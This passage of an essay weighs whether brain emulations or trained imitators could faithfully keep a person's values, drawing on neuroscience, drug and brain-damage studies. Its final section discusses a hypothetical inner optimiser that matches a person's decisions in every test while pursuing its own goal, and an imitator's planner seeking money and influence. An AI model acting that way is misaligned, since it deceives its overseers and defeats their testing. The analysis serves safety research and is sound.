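Builders might record a brain's activity and adjust a model until the model's activity matches, instead of measuring all of the brain's machinery. But very different machinery can produce the same activity. The best-known evidence comes from a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Three types of neuron in it fire in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm.

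Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different neurons and synapse strengths. About 450,000 of them produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real animals, and some of these had nearly identical rhythms but very different synapses and neurons. The later paper *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a collection of model circuits whose neurons all start and stop firing in the same order, with similar timing, although seven of the circuits' 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values.

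*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has far more parameters than its output has features, so many combinations of parameters must give much the same output. The differences between these combinations stay hidden until something disturbs the circuit.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the speed of a circuit's rhythm depends only on the product of two strengths. A circuit with strengths 2 and 6 runs at the same speed as one with strengths 3 and 4, since both products are 12. If warming adds 1 to the first strength in each circuit, the products become 3 × 6 = 18 and 4 × 4 = 16, so their speeds no longer match.

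Real circuits behave similarly. In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) warmed the circuits of individual crabs. The neurons kept almost the same relative timing from 7 to 23°C. The timing varied more from crab to crab at higher temperatures, and the rhythm broke down under extreme heat but recovered when the circuit cooled.

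Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) changed the acidity of the fluid around the same circuit and around one that drives the crab's heart. The rhythms generally survived across a wide range, from pH 6.1 to pH 8.8, but their sensitivity varied a great deal between animals. The researchers thought this was probably because the animals produced similar rhythms with different underlying machinery.

This is distribution shift in a model of neurons. A model fitted to neural activity under normal conditions can predict that activity accurately and still have the wrong mechanisms, just as two models of Rosa's decisions can agree on all her old files and disagree about a billion-pound grant. When conditions change, the model's behaviour depends on those mechanisms. An emulation of Rosa's brain may have no real body, receive imperfect imitations of her hormones and never need to sleep, and each of these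 differences changes the conditions under which her circuits normally work.

The crab results are also partly reassuring, because the animals' circuits all work despite their differences, so an emulation might not need every parameter to be exactly right. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* presents a way to find the whole range of parameters that fit a recording, rather than one best fit, and applies it to a crab circuit with 31 parameters. Builders could use such a method to learn which errors would stop a circuit from working.

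Two crab circuits are also easier to tell apart than the three Rosas in inverse reinforcement learning, who behave identically in every possible situation. The circuits usually respond differently to some disturbance, so experimenters can distinguish them if they find it.

Another option is to measure the brain's mechanisms directly, and a scan of its wiring would do part of this. However, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm in a model of the crab circuit withstands changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. A wiring diagram shows where the synapses are but gives little information about those electrical properties. If human brains are also more sensitive to those properties, the diagram would omit some of what a copy most needs to get right.

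### How far emulation has got

Researchers have mapped the complete neural wiring of only a few small animals. The table shows the state of this work as described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in several individuals | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, with checking still under way | About 80%, roughly once a second |
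| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Most of the brain, but without reliably separating single neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in hospital patients |

The cost of reconstructing a neuron is falling quickly, from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Recording from living brains is harder because light scatters in tissue. Researchers can see single neurons only about a millimetre into a mouse's brain, and according to the report, recording every neuron in a mouse is physically infeasible for now. For a brain of Rosa's size, the builders would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and chemistry.

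No animal has yet been emulated faithfully, not even the worm *C. elegans*, though researchers first published its wiring in 1986. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal is BAAIWorm. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, its muscles and the fluid around it, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. But its synapses have fixed strengths, so it can't learn, and it isn't a copy of any particular worm.

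Even for simple animals, it matters which individual is copied. Two worms of the same age can differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. Genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left. Genetically identical mice differ in how anxious and sociable they are, and a good emulation of an average mouse would miss these differences.

### What a wiring diagram predicts

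The wiring of the fly's brain is surprisingly informative. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of more than 127,000 of its neurons and about 50 million connections. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used each neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. They then had only one number left to adjust, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. They chose it so that activating the sugar-tasting neurons would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

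The model then agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results about feeding and grooming. Some of these concerned which neurons respond to a taste, and others what happens when an experimenter silences or activates a neuron. The model also led to the discovery that certain taste neurons inhibit feeding. This is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function, and that a model can use that information despite some very crude assumptions. The model treats neurons as silent until something activates them, and it leaves out most of the brain's slower chemical signals.

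However, feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, and the researchers already knew a good deal about the circuits behind them. The experiments tested what a fly does when it tastes sugar. They didn't test how its preferences change after a month of bad sugar, which is the kind of question that matters more for Rosa.

Some signals also bypass the wiring. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on others at a distance. The worm makes more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and as of 2025 no simulation of the worm included them.

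### What recordings add

Recordings can supply some of what the wiring leaves out, such as how fast each neuron fires and how strongly it responds, and the builders can check the model against them. But building a model from recordings alone takes a huge amount of data. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Each time the amount of data doubled, the error of their best-scaling type of network fell by a factor of about 1.57. Predicting roughly nine times as many steps ahead would take about 30 times as much data, or some 8,400 worms. Rosa has only one brain, and other people's recordings would not show what is peculiar to it.

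In a similar project on zebrafish, Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about an hour and a half of recordings from one fish in eight situations, such as flashing lights or moving stripes. Adding recordings from two other fish did not improve the model. It generalized better to a ninth situation that was not in its training data when predicting the next moment than when predicting later ones.

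Experiments that disturb the brain give more information for the same effort. Cowley and colleagues (2024) watched 459 pairs of courting flies, and in each male they could silence one of 23 types of visual neuron. They then trained a model on the males' movements and songs, switching off the unit that matched any silenced neuron type. Although they never trained the model on brain activity, its units' responses correlated with those of the real neurons at about 0.35. That is far from a match, but it shows that behaviour can reveal something about how the brain works if experimenters also disturb the brain.

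Knowing how neurons are wired together can make such experiments more efficient. Only about 0.01% of the possible pairs of neurons in the fly's brain are directly connected. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) point out that if unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, experimenters could test only about one in ten thousand pairs. But experimenters can't silence Rosa's neurons one at a time to see how her grants change.

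### Mouse vision and unfamiliar images

Models of how mice see have had the clearest success in new situations. Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex while mice watched a total of 900 minutes of natural films. They trained a neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the film, the position of the mouse's pupils and its running speed. All the mice shared one part of the network, and only the other parts were retrained for each new mouse. This worked better than training a separate network for every mouse.

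The network predicted responses to kinds of images absent from its training, such as noise patterns. Its artificial neurons also responded most strongly to the same positions and orientations as the real ones. So a model of brain activity can handle at least some distribution shift if its training is varied enough. The network had no map of the brain's wiring, so it is a simulation of the visual cortex and not an emulation.

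The change from natural films to noise is still modest, because the same neurons do much the same job for both. Seeing also differs from valuing, so a model might predict exactly how Rosa's visual cortex responds to a photograph of a closed clinic but leave out whatever makes her miserable about it.

A more detailed model of the same brain area shows that a good match on one measure can hide errors on another. Billeh and colleagues (2020) modelled about 230,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex and compared the simulated firing with recordings from mice watching moving stripes. Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) later checked the model against a different measurement, the flow of electric current between layers of the cortex. The model didn't match, so they had to change its connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas. They could do this because mice were available for new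 recordings.

Every current method for mapping individual synapses destroys the brain, so the scan would kill Rosa. The trustees would have to finish interviewing and testing her beforehand. If the emulation later did something strange, nobody could ask her whether she would have done the same.

### The rules by which a brain changes

The 2026 memo divides emulation into two tasks, scanning the state of a particular brain and learning the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. According to the memo, the rules for fast signalling, from milliseconds to seconds, are probably tractable, because scientists have tested the basic equations for decades and people can often still think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue. The main question is how much detail the emulation needs for each neuron.

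The slower rules, called *update rules*, are much less certain. They govern how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and how new ones form and old ones disappear over days and weeks. These changes determine what a person learns and remembers. Most models leave them out and keep the strength of every synapse fixed, which the author compares to freezing the weights of an artificial neural network. A frozen emulation of Rosa might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

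Researchers can't directly observe the rules at work in a living brain, because the methods that show individual synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue and so give only one snapshot. One proposal is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and examine them at different times. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. No one knows how many would be enough. Most differences between people probably lie in the wiring rather than the rules, so researchers might have to pay most of this cost only once.

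Small errors in these rules could add up. Suppose one kind of event multiplies the strength of a certain type of synapse in Rosa's brain by 1.01, another kind divides it by 1.01, and the two happen equally often. On average, the synapse's strength stays the same. If the emulation instead multiplies it by 1.011 after the first kind of event, an error of a tenth of a percent, then after a thousand events of each kind the synapse will be (1.011/1.01)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 2.7, times as strong as it should be. A shared error in the scan would also affect many synapses at once, but an error in a rule keeps growing as the emulation runs. Real brains have processes that pull their activity back towards a normal level, and these would limit the damage if the builders had copied them correctly too.

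Drugs, genes and lack of sleep can all alter mood or memory through molecular changes, which the author takes as evidence that the update rules are sensitive. On this view, an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably still be coherent. It would be recognisably Rosa, but with altered learning, emotions and personality, like someone who had been taking a drug for a long time. The wrong rules might also push it into states that no living brain can reach, with unpredictable results.

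For the trustees this is worse than an emulation that talks nonsense, which they would notice. An emulation with a perfect scan and slightly wrong rules could pass every test of memory, skill and opinion on its first day. Its values might then drift over the next few years, and the trustees could easily mistake the drift for Rosa growing into the job. Freezing the synapses would stop the drift but also keep the emulation from remembering yesterday's applications. The prediction is untested, since no emulation of a mammal exists, and it assumes the analogy with drugs is a good one.

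### Would emulations make AI safer?

The memo mainly examines whether emulations could reduce the danger when AI first matches and then exceeds human abilities. Its author expects them to come too late. Experts' estimates of when a human brain could be emulated start in the mid-2040s, and most are for an emulation that runs for a few seconds. The author expects AI with general human-level abilities within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even with help from such AI, an emulation would probably take at least another year, because neurons take months to mature in a dish and a brain takes months to slice and scan.

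The first emulations would also be expensive. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would occupy 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $40,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times human speed. At that price and speed, a working year of 2,000 hours of Rosa's thought would cost between $16 million and $80 million. A charity with an enormous budget might pay that, but nobody could run thousands of trusted people cheaply. The low speed would help the trustees in one way, because the emulation would have less time to drift between their checks.

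Emulations might still be worth the price if they had something that other AI lacks. The author considers four possibilities: that an emulation is a specific person, that it has human values by construction, that its abilities are known and limited, and that the public might trust it. The author dismisses the last two fairly quickly, because engineers can limit an ordinary AI more easily, and people who want human oversight can use living humans with AI tools. The first two possibilities suggest three uses, and the author doubts all of them:

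- **Running copies of trusted people.** Cost and timing count against this, and so does fidelity, since a poor emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect one might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances, which is also Dai's worry. The author adds that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have put far more work into aligning and testing it.
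- **Making an emulation smarter until it is superintelligent.** Everyone else would have to hold back from improving ordinary AI, which would already be more capable. Small chemical changes can alter a personality, and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change, whose effects would be hard to interpret.
- **Studying an emulation as a working example of human values.** Language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text, and researchers can interview living people without killing them.

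According to the memo, the case for emulations is strongest if governments have agreed to halt AI development long enough to build them. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that politics would then permit such a halt, for a combined chance of 1%. These numbers are guesses, but the argument does not depend much on their exact values.

One reader replied that the memo was correct and important, and that emulation was a bad investment of time or money for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Wyeth's essay provides grounds to disagree. If he is right that emulation is necessary, it matters much less that ordinary AI is cheaper and arrives sooner, because that AI would have the wrong values. The memo's author would presumably answer that Wyeth hasn't shown this, and that a slightly inaccurate emulation would have the wrong values too.

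The comparison with language models is also less one-sided than the memo suggests. Engineers could read the state of every simulated neuron in an emulation, but they would not understand those states. Sandberg and Bostrom count it as an advantage that builders can copy a brain without understanding it, but the trustees would then have a mind they could run and not explain. And since digital twins often missed what distinguishes one person from another, a living Rosa is a better source of information about her particular values than a language model, at least until she retires or dies.

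The memo leaves aside whether emulations might matter in the longer run, for example by taking part in a very long period of reflection on what humanity should do. So its author could accept that a near-perfect emulation would keep Rosa's values better than any other copy, and still deny that anyone will build one in time to help.

### Partial success

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems in brain emulation would be quite bad, because transferring some of the brain's abilities to a computer is much easier than transferring all of them. A project that stopped partway might have discovered how the cortex learns so quickly, but not what makes people care about each other. Anyone could then use the discovery to build a capable, brain-like AI without human values. According to the same argument, the research probably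 won't fully succeed.

How serious this is depends on how much AI developers would learn from the research. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because recent progress in AI has owed very little to neuroscience. That estimate is an average, and the memo allows for a small chance that brains work in some important way that AI developers have missed. Funders could lower the risk by paying for better scanning before better models of neurons, since a wiring diagram is probably less useful to an AI developer than a learning rule. But an emulation that keeps Rosa's values also needs the learning rules, so funders could only postpone the more dangerous research.

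## How brain changes alter a person's values

Nobody can yet test how many errors an emulation of Rosa could contain before it stopped caring about rural clinics. The nearest evidence comes from the many people whose brains were changed by disease, surgery or drugs, and whose families knew them beforehand. In these cases, the size of the brain change is a poor predictor of how it affects the person's choices.

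### Losing half the brain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a series of 71 such children, about seven years old on average, whose cognitive performance changed little after the operation. In a smaller series in *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, 26% of the patients had significant cognitive impairment. All the others could attend an ordinary school or one adapted to their physical disability, and two finished university. Results depend heavily on the original disease. According to *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly*, 70–92% of patients born with one malformed, oversized hemisphere have a moderate or severe intellectual disability long after surgery.

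These cases don't show that an emulation could also lose half its neurons, because the missing hemisphere was usually working badly already and the patients had time to adapt. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* studied patients who had lived with epilepsy for a median of nine years before the operation, so the healthier hemisphere may already have taken over much of the work. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who lost their language-dominant hemisphere. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal, but this took between 3 and 8.3 years. An emulation with fixed synapses could not recover like this. These studies measured intelligence and language, and Rosa could keep both while losing her concern for her applicants.

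Slow loss of cells can also leave someone much the same. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually kills the neurons that control movement. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked relatives of 58 people with ALS how much the patient was still the same person underneath, and their answers averaged 4.2 out of 5. But the disease mostly spares the rest of the brain, so this is only weak evidence that a person could lose the same number of neurons at random and remain much the same.

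### What deep cooling implies

For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation. If the brain gets cold enough, its electrical activity stops, yet patients can wake up afterwards with their memories and characters apparently intact. Whatever makes Rosa care about rural clinics is therefore probably stored in something more durable than continuous electrical activity, such as the connections between neurons and the molecules that set their strength. That would help anyone trying to build an emulation from a preserved brain, because a scan of one can record structure but not activity.

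Deep cooling does not always silence the brain, so this argument has to rely on patients whose brains did go silent. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that 75–88% of patients still have detectable brain activity at 20°C, and that in one study, patients had to be cooled to 12.7°C before activity stopped in more than 95% of them. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* describes an attempt to monitor 36 patients while their circulation was stopped. Only nine gave usable recordings, and three of those showed slow waves.

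Researchers have also mostly measured things other than values. *Effect of moderate hypothermic circulatory arrest on neurological outcomes in elderly patients* cites a study in which people who had this kind of surgery, most of whom were deeply cooled, later had a similar life expectancy and quality of life to coronary patients whose circulation had not been stopped. Someone would surely have noticed if patients often woke up indifferent to their children, but a small change in what patients cared about could have been missed.

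Cooling doesn't show how much chemistry an emulation needs either. A cold brain keeps its receptors and proteins as well as its wiring, so the evidence fits several of the levels on Sandberg and Bostrom's list equally well. The protection is also temporary. According to *Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass*, doctors generally consider 30–40 minutes at 18°C safe for children. In infants with one heart defect, IQ scores fall significantly when circulation stops for more than 42 minutes.

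### Dopamine drugs and compulsive behaviour

People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical signal involved in movement and in learning from rewards. Many patients take dopamine agonists, which activate the same receptors as dopamine. Some develop impulse-control disorders, in which they compulsively gamble, shop, eat or seek sex.

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 Parkinson's patients, in research that MDedge reported from a conference. They found a current impulse control disorder in 17% of patients taking dopamine agonists and 7% of the others, an odds ratio of about 2.7. Compulsive gambling, shopping, sexual behaviour and binge eating were all more common among patients on the drugs.

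A single survey misses people who develop an impulse control disorder later. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2018) followed 411 patients through yearly interviews with doctors for up to five years. Of those who had no disorder at the start, an estimated 46% developed one within five years. The figure was 52% for patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12% for those who never had. Disorders were more common with higher doses and with longer treatment, and they gradually cleared up after patients stopped taking the drug.

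Parkinson's disease itself does not seem to cause impulse-control disorders. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people. About the same share of each group reported some impulsive or compulsive symptom (18.5% of the patients and 20.3% of the healthy people), although the patients had already lost dopamine neurons. Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders*, combined studies of people who took dopamine agonists for pituitary tumours rather than Parkinson's. These patients' odds of a disorder were about 2.4 times those of people who did not take the drugs. None of the studies assigned the drug at random, and Bilbao and colleagues rated them all at serious risk of confounding.

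Other groups of Parkinson's patients show the same pattern but very different rates. In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found impulse control disorders in 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 others, close to Weintraub's figures. In Shanghai, Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients*, found them in only nine of 217 patients. In the Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, patients with these disorders were also more likely to have had impulsive personalities before they fell ill. The same chemical error might therefore do more harm in an emulation of one person than of another.

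The drugs may not change what patients value. Someone with an impulse-control disorder has trouble resisting urges, and may be ashamed of gambling even while doing it. A copy of Rosa with a similar fault might sincerely tell the trustees that it cared most about rural clinics, but this would hardly reassure them if it had already spent the money on something else.

The trustees might also be slow to find out. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* notes that researchers first published the link in 2006, several years after doctors began prescribing the newer agonists, and that few patients mention such problems unless asked. A standard questionnaire may not help, since in six of the studies that Bilbao and colleagues reviewed, patients on the drugs did not score significantly higher on a widely used scale of impulsiveness. It would be safer to watch how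 the copy spends money and ask the people who work with it.

Doctors can switch off *deep brain stimulation*, in which implanted electrodes send pulses into a small region of the brain, but its effects are hard to isolate in Parkinson's disease because the patient's medicine often changes too. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease* presents the stimulation as a way to control impulsive behaviour because it allows patients to take less of their dopamine drugs. If a patient becomes calmer or more reckless after the operation, the stimulation, the lower dose and the advance of the disease are all possible causes. To separate them, researchers would have to compare the same patient with the stimulator on and off at the same dose.

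### Serotonin and the price of pain

Citalopram, a common antidepressant, increases the effect of the chemical signal serotonin. In an experiment described by NEJM Clinician, 24 healthy volunteers took citalopram, a placebo and a drug that acts on noradrenaline at different times, without knowing which they were taking. They then judged moral dilemmas. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010) reports that, when the harm was emotionally vivid, volunteers were more likely to call a harmful act forbidden on citalopram than on the other two. The effect was stronger in people with high empathy.

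*Normal Human Variation* warns against reading too much into this, since the dilemmas were hypothetical and often had no agreed answer. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues later tested choices with real consequences in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015). Each participant made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The money was always for the participant, but the shocks were for the participant in some choices and for a stranger in others. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out.

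They described each participant's choices with a formula. If one option offers Δm more money and Δs more shocks than the other, its extra value is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where κ, between 0 and 1, is how much the person minds the shocks. (The full model also allows people to weigh losses more heavily than gains.) The two options are equally good when the extra money per shock is κ/(1 − κ). With money in pounds, a κ of 0.26 puts the price of a shock at about 35p, and a κ of 0.375 puts it at 60p.

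A single dose of citalopram made people put a higher price on pain, whether they or a stranger would suffer it. Among 89 people who took either the drug or a placebo, the average price of a shock to oneself was 35p on the placebo and 60p on the drug. For a shock to a stranger, the averages were 44p and 73p. People on citalopram felt the shocks as strongly as the others did, and their moods did not explain the difference. Larger doses relative to body weight had larger effects.

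In a separate group of 86 people, Crockett and colleagues tested levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. People on the placebo demanded more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves, but those on levodopa showed no significant difference. The levodopa group chose to give the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment than the placebo group did. This result was weaker than the one for citalopram, but a direct test found no statistically significant difference between the two drugs in this respect.

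An emulation with a similar error in its chemistry could remain calm, coherent and good at arithmetic while giving the wrong weight to everyone's suffering. If Rosa's copy minded harm twice as much as she did, a few serious side effects might lead it to refuse a vaccine programme that she would have funded. A copy that minded harm half as much might fund a drug trial that would appal her.

These effects come from single doses, but an emulation would run with its errors for years. Longer trials have tested escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects* (2023) found that after at least three weeks, volunteers on the drug were less sensitive to reinforcement than those on a placebo, but did not differ significantly on the other tests of thinking and emotion. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning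 following three-week escitalopram* compared 32 people on the drug with 32 on a placebo and found that the drug reduced learning from punishment. Neither trial repeated the experiment with shocks, so they don't show whether the stronger aversion to pain would last. They suggest that signalling chemistry affects how people learn as well as what they choose. A copy of Rosa that learned too little from bad results might keep funding a failing clinic long after she would have stopped.

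### Knowing the rules without feeling them

People need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, for normal guilt, shame and compassion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six adults with damage to this region on both sides. Their full-scale IQs ranged from 84 to 143, but all had abnormally weak bodily reactions to disturbing pictures, and nearly all had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with twelve people who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people.

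Everyone judged 50 imaginary situations. In 13 of them, a person could prevent a greater harm by doing something dreadful, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. The six patients' odds of endorsing the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group, a difference that was only just statistically significant, and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. But all six patients, like almost everyone else, rejected acts that had no such justification, such as abandoning a baby to avoid looking after it. They also gave normal answers when the harm was less direct. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules and relied on them when no feeling decided their answer.

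*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several other studies with similar results, including studies of patients with head injuries or dementia. Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with this damage were less willing than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save others.

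A copy of Rosa with the first kind of damage would pass an easy test, such as refusing to fund torture and explaining why. But it would choose differently from her when a large benefit to many people required doing something terrible to a few, and it would probably face more of these choices with a vast budget than she did with her old one.

### When families see a different person

Frontotemporal dementia often damages the frontal lobes and can make people dishonest, tactless and indifferent to others. According to *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, patients with the behavioural form of the disease often treat accidental harm as deliberate and attempted harm as acceptable. Unlike the six patients with ventromedial damage, they also have great difficulty with easy moral cases.

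Strohminger and Nichols compared how families see such patients with how families see people who have other diseases. They recruited 248 people, mostly spouses, from online support groups. The table gives the average ratings.

| | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 58 | 114 | 76 |
| Still the same person underneath (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Seems like a stranger (1–4) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
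| Illness impairs daily life (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life to about the same degree, so general disability does not explain the differences in the other rows. The researchers then estimated the separate effect of each symptom, across all three diseases, on how much the patient's identity seemed to have changed. Change in moral traits such as honesty, loyalty and compassion was by far the best predictor. A one standard deviation difference in moral change went with a 0.73 standard deviation difference in perceived identity change. Difficulty with language had a small effect (0.15). Memory loss, depression and changes in traits such as humour, curiosity and creativity had no measurable effect.

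*Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship* supports part of this, since it found that neither memory problems nor depression in a person with dementia was related to how continuous the marriage felt to the spouse. But Strohminger and Nichols had the same relative rate both the patient's moral change and the loss of identity, and a wife whose husband has become cruel may give harsh answers to both questions. It's also hard to tell whether people who say a patient is no longer the same person mean it literally or only mean that the patient is very different, a problem *The moral self and moral duties* raises about such judgements in general.

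Either meaning would do for the trustees. Rosa's sister could probably recognise a large moral change in a copy, even if it remembered their whole childhood. A copy that forgot names but was as kind and stubborn as ever might have kept most of what matters. Memory tests would wrongly rank the first copy above the second. However, most of the relatives in the study saw the patient every day, and they had first noticed symptoms an average of eight years earlier. Rosa's sister would learn much less from one conversation with the copy.

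### From patients to copies

Answers to dilemmas are weak evidence about values. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients with ventromedial damage seem coldly calculating in dilemmas but do the opposite when real money is at stake. In a game where one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses, these patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, and lose money as a result. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. The evidence from gambling, paid choices about shocks and years of family life is more relevant to the trustees because it concerns what people did.

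Patients also differ in age, earlier personality, the cause of the damage and the drugs they take. With only six patients, as in Koenigs and colleagues' study, it is hard to know how much of any difference came from the damaged region. The drug experiments on healthy volunteers avoid this problem by assigning people to a drug or a placebo, but they involve much smaller changes over much shorter periods.

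A living brain can also compensate for damage in ways that an emulation might not. If the emulation's update rules were wrong or missing, it might never recover from an error that a child's brain would work around in a few years. Relying on medical cases would then lead researchers to underestimate the danger of the emulation's errors. But engineers could correct a faulty chemical setting in an emulation and restart it from an earlier state, which no doctor can do for a patient.

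Some evidence suggests that uniform errors in signalling chemistry pose a greater risk to values than scattered errors in wiring. The strongest comes from Parkinson's disease, where patients who had lost dopamine neurons were no more impulsive than healthy people until they took drugs that act on dopamine receptors throughout the brain. Citalopram likewise changed how people traded money against pain without damaging any connections. Yet no study has compared a chemical error with a wiring error of the same size. None of these patients had small errors scattered evenly over all their synapses, and removing a hemisphere is a very different kind of change.

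The claim also leaves out location. The lesions and the dementia that most damaged people's consciences destroyed tissue in particular regions, so faulty wiring can be as dangerous as faulty chemistry if it is concentrated in one of those regions. A scan that missed 2% of the connections in Rosa's brain might do little harm if the gaps were spread evenly, but a great deal if most of them were in her ventromedial cortex.

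The evidence also does not show that tiny chemical errors would be disastrous. Yudkowsky gave the example of a slight error in serotonin producing a psychopath, but a full dose of citalopram made people somewhat more reluctant to cause pain. Most of the patients on dopamine agonists in Weintraub's survey had no impulse-control disorder at the time. The effects of both drugs grew with the dose, which suggests that a 1% error would usually have much less effect than a prescription. Still, a moderate error could change Rosa's grants without making the emulation seem ill. Its builders would need separate error limits for each signalling chemical and each region, because an average over the whole brain could hide the errors most likely to change what the emulation cares about.

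## Whether an accurate imitator could have goals of its own

An emulation with faulty chemistry goes wrong by accident, but a trained model of Rosa could go wrong because it was pursuing a different goal. Training rewards accurate predictions, whatever process inside the model produces them. That process could be an *inner optimiser* (also called a mesa-optimiser), which searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. It might match Rosa's decisions for as long as that served its goal, and then stop. The trustees would see excellent accuracy in every test, and then give a vast budget to a system whose goal had nothing to do with clinics.

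The danger of an imitator having its own goals applies mainly to copies trained to match what Rosa does or says. An emulation built from a scan contains the processes in her brain, so its goals should come from her or from copying errors. But when a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until a model predicts Rosa, nobody chooses how the model makes those predictions.

### The case for trusting an imitator

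Cohen and Hutter begin their case for imitators by pointing out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept everyone's death. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, but an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. They conclude that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe needs a careful argument for every step.

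One reader objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody could, so history is weak evidence about who would if they could. The reader thought at least 10% of people would probably take $10 trillion without broad consent if they had the chance. A defender of the paper replied that people usually gain power gradually, that most people lose interest in more money once they are rich, and that a ruler who enjoys praise needs other people alive to give it. The first reader also doubted that many people would want human extinction, but thought imitators would be safe because they would lack extraordinary powers, not because they would have human motives.

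The trustees are about to give Rosa's copy far more power than she ever had, so the fact that she never seized power shouldn't reassure them much. She would be horrified by human extinction however large her budget, which is more reassuring. The question is then whether training could produce a copy that matches her record without sharing that horror.

### Whether perfect planning is simpler than human planning

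Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, describes one way this could happen:

1. If a flexible model learns to imitate a person's decisions, and its training favours simple solutions, it should end up with something close to the process behind those decisions, which includes planning.
2. It won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It may therefore contain a planner with the wrong aims, which would probably seek things that help with many aims, such as money and influence.

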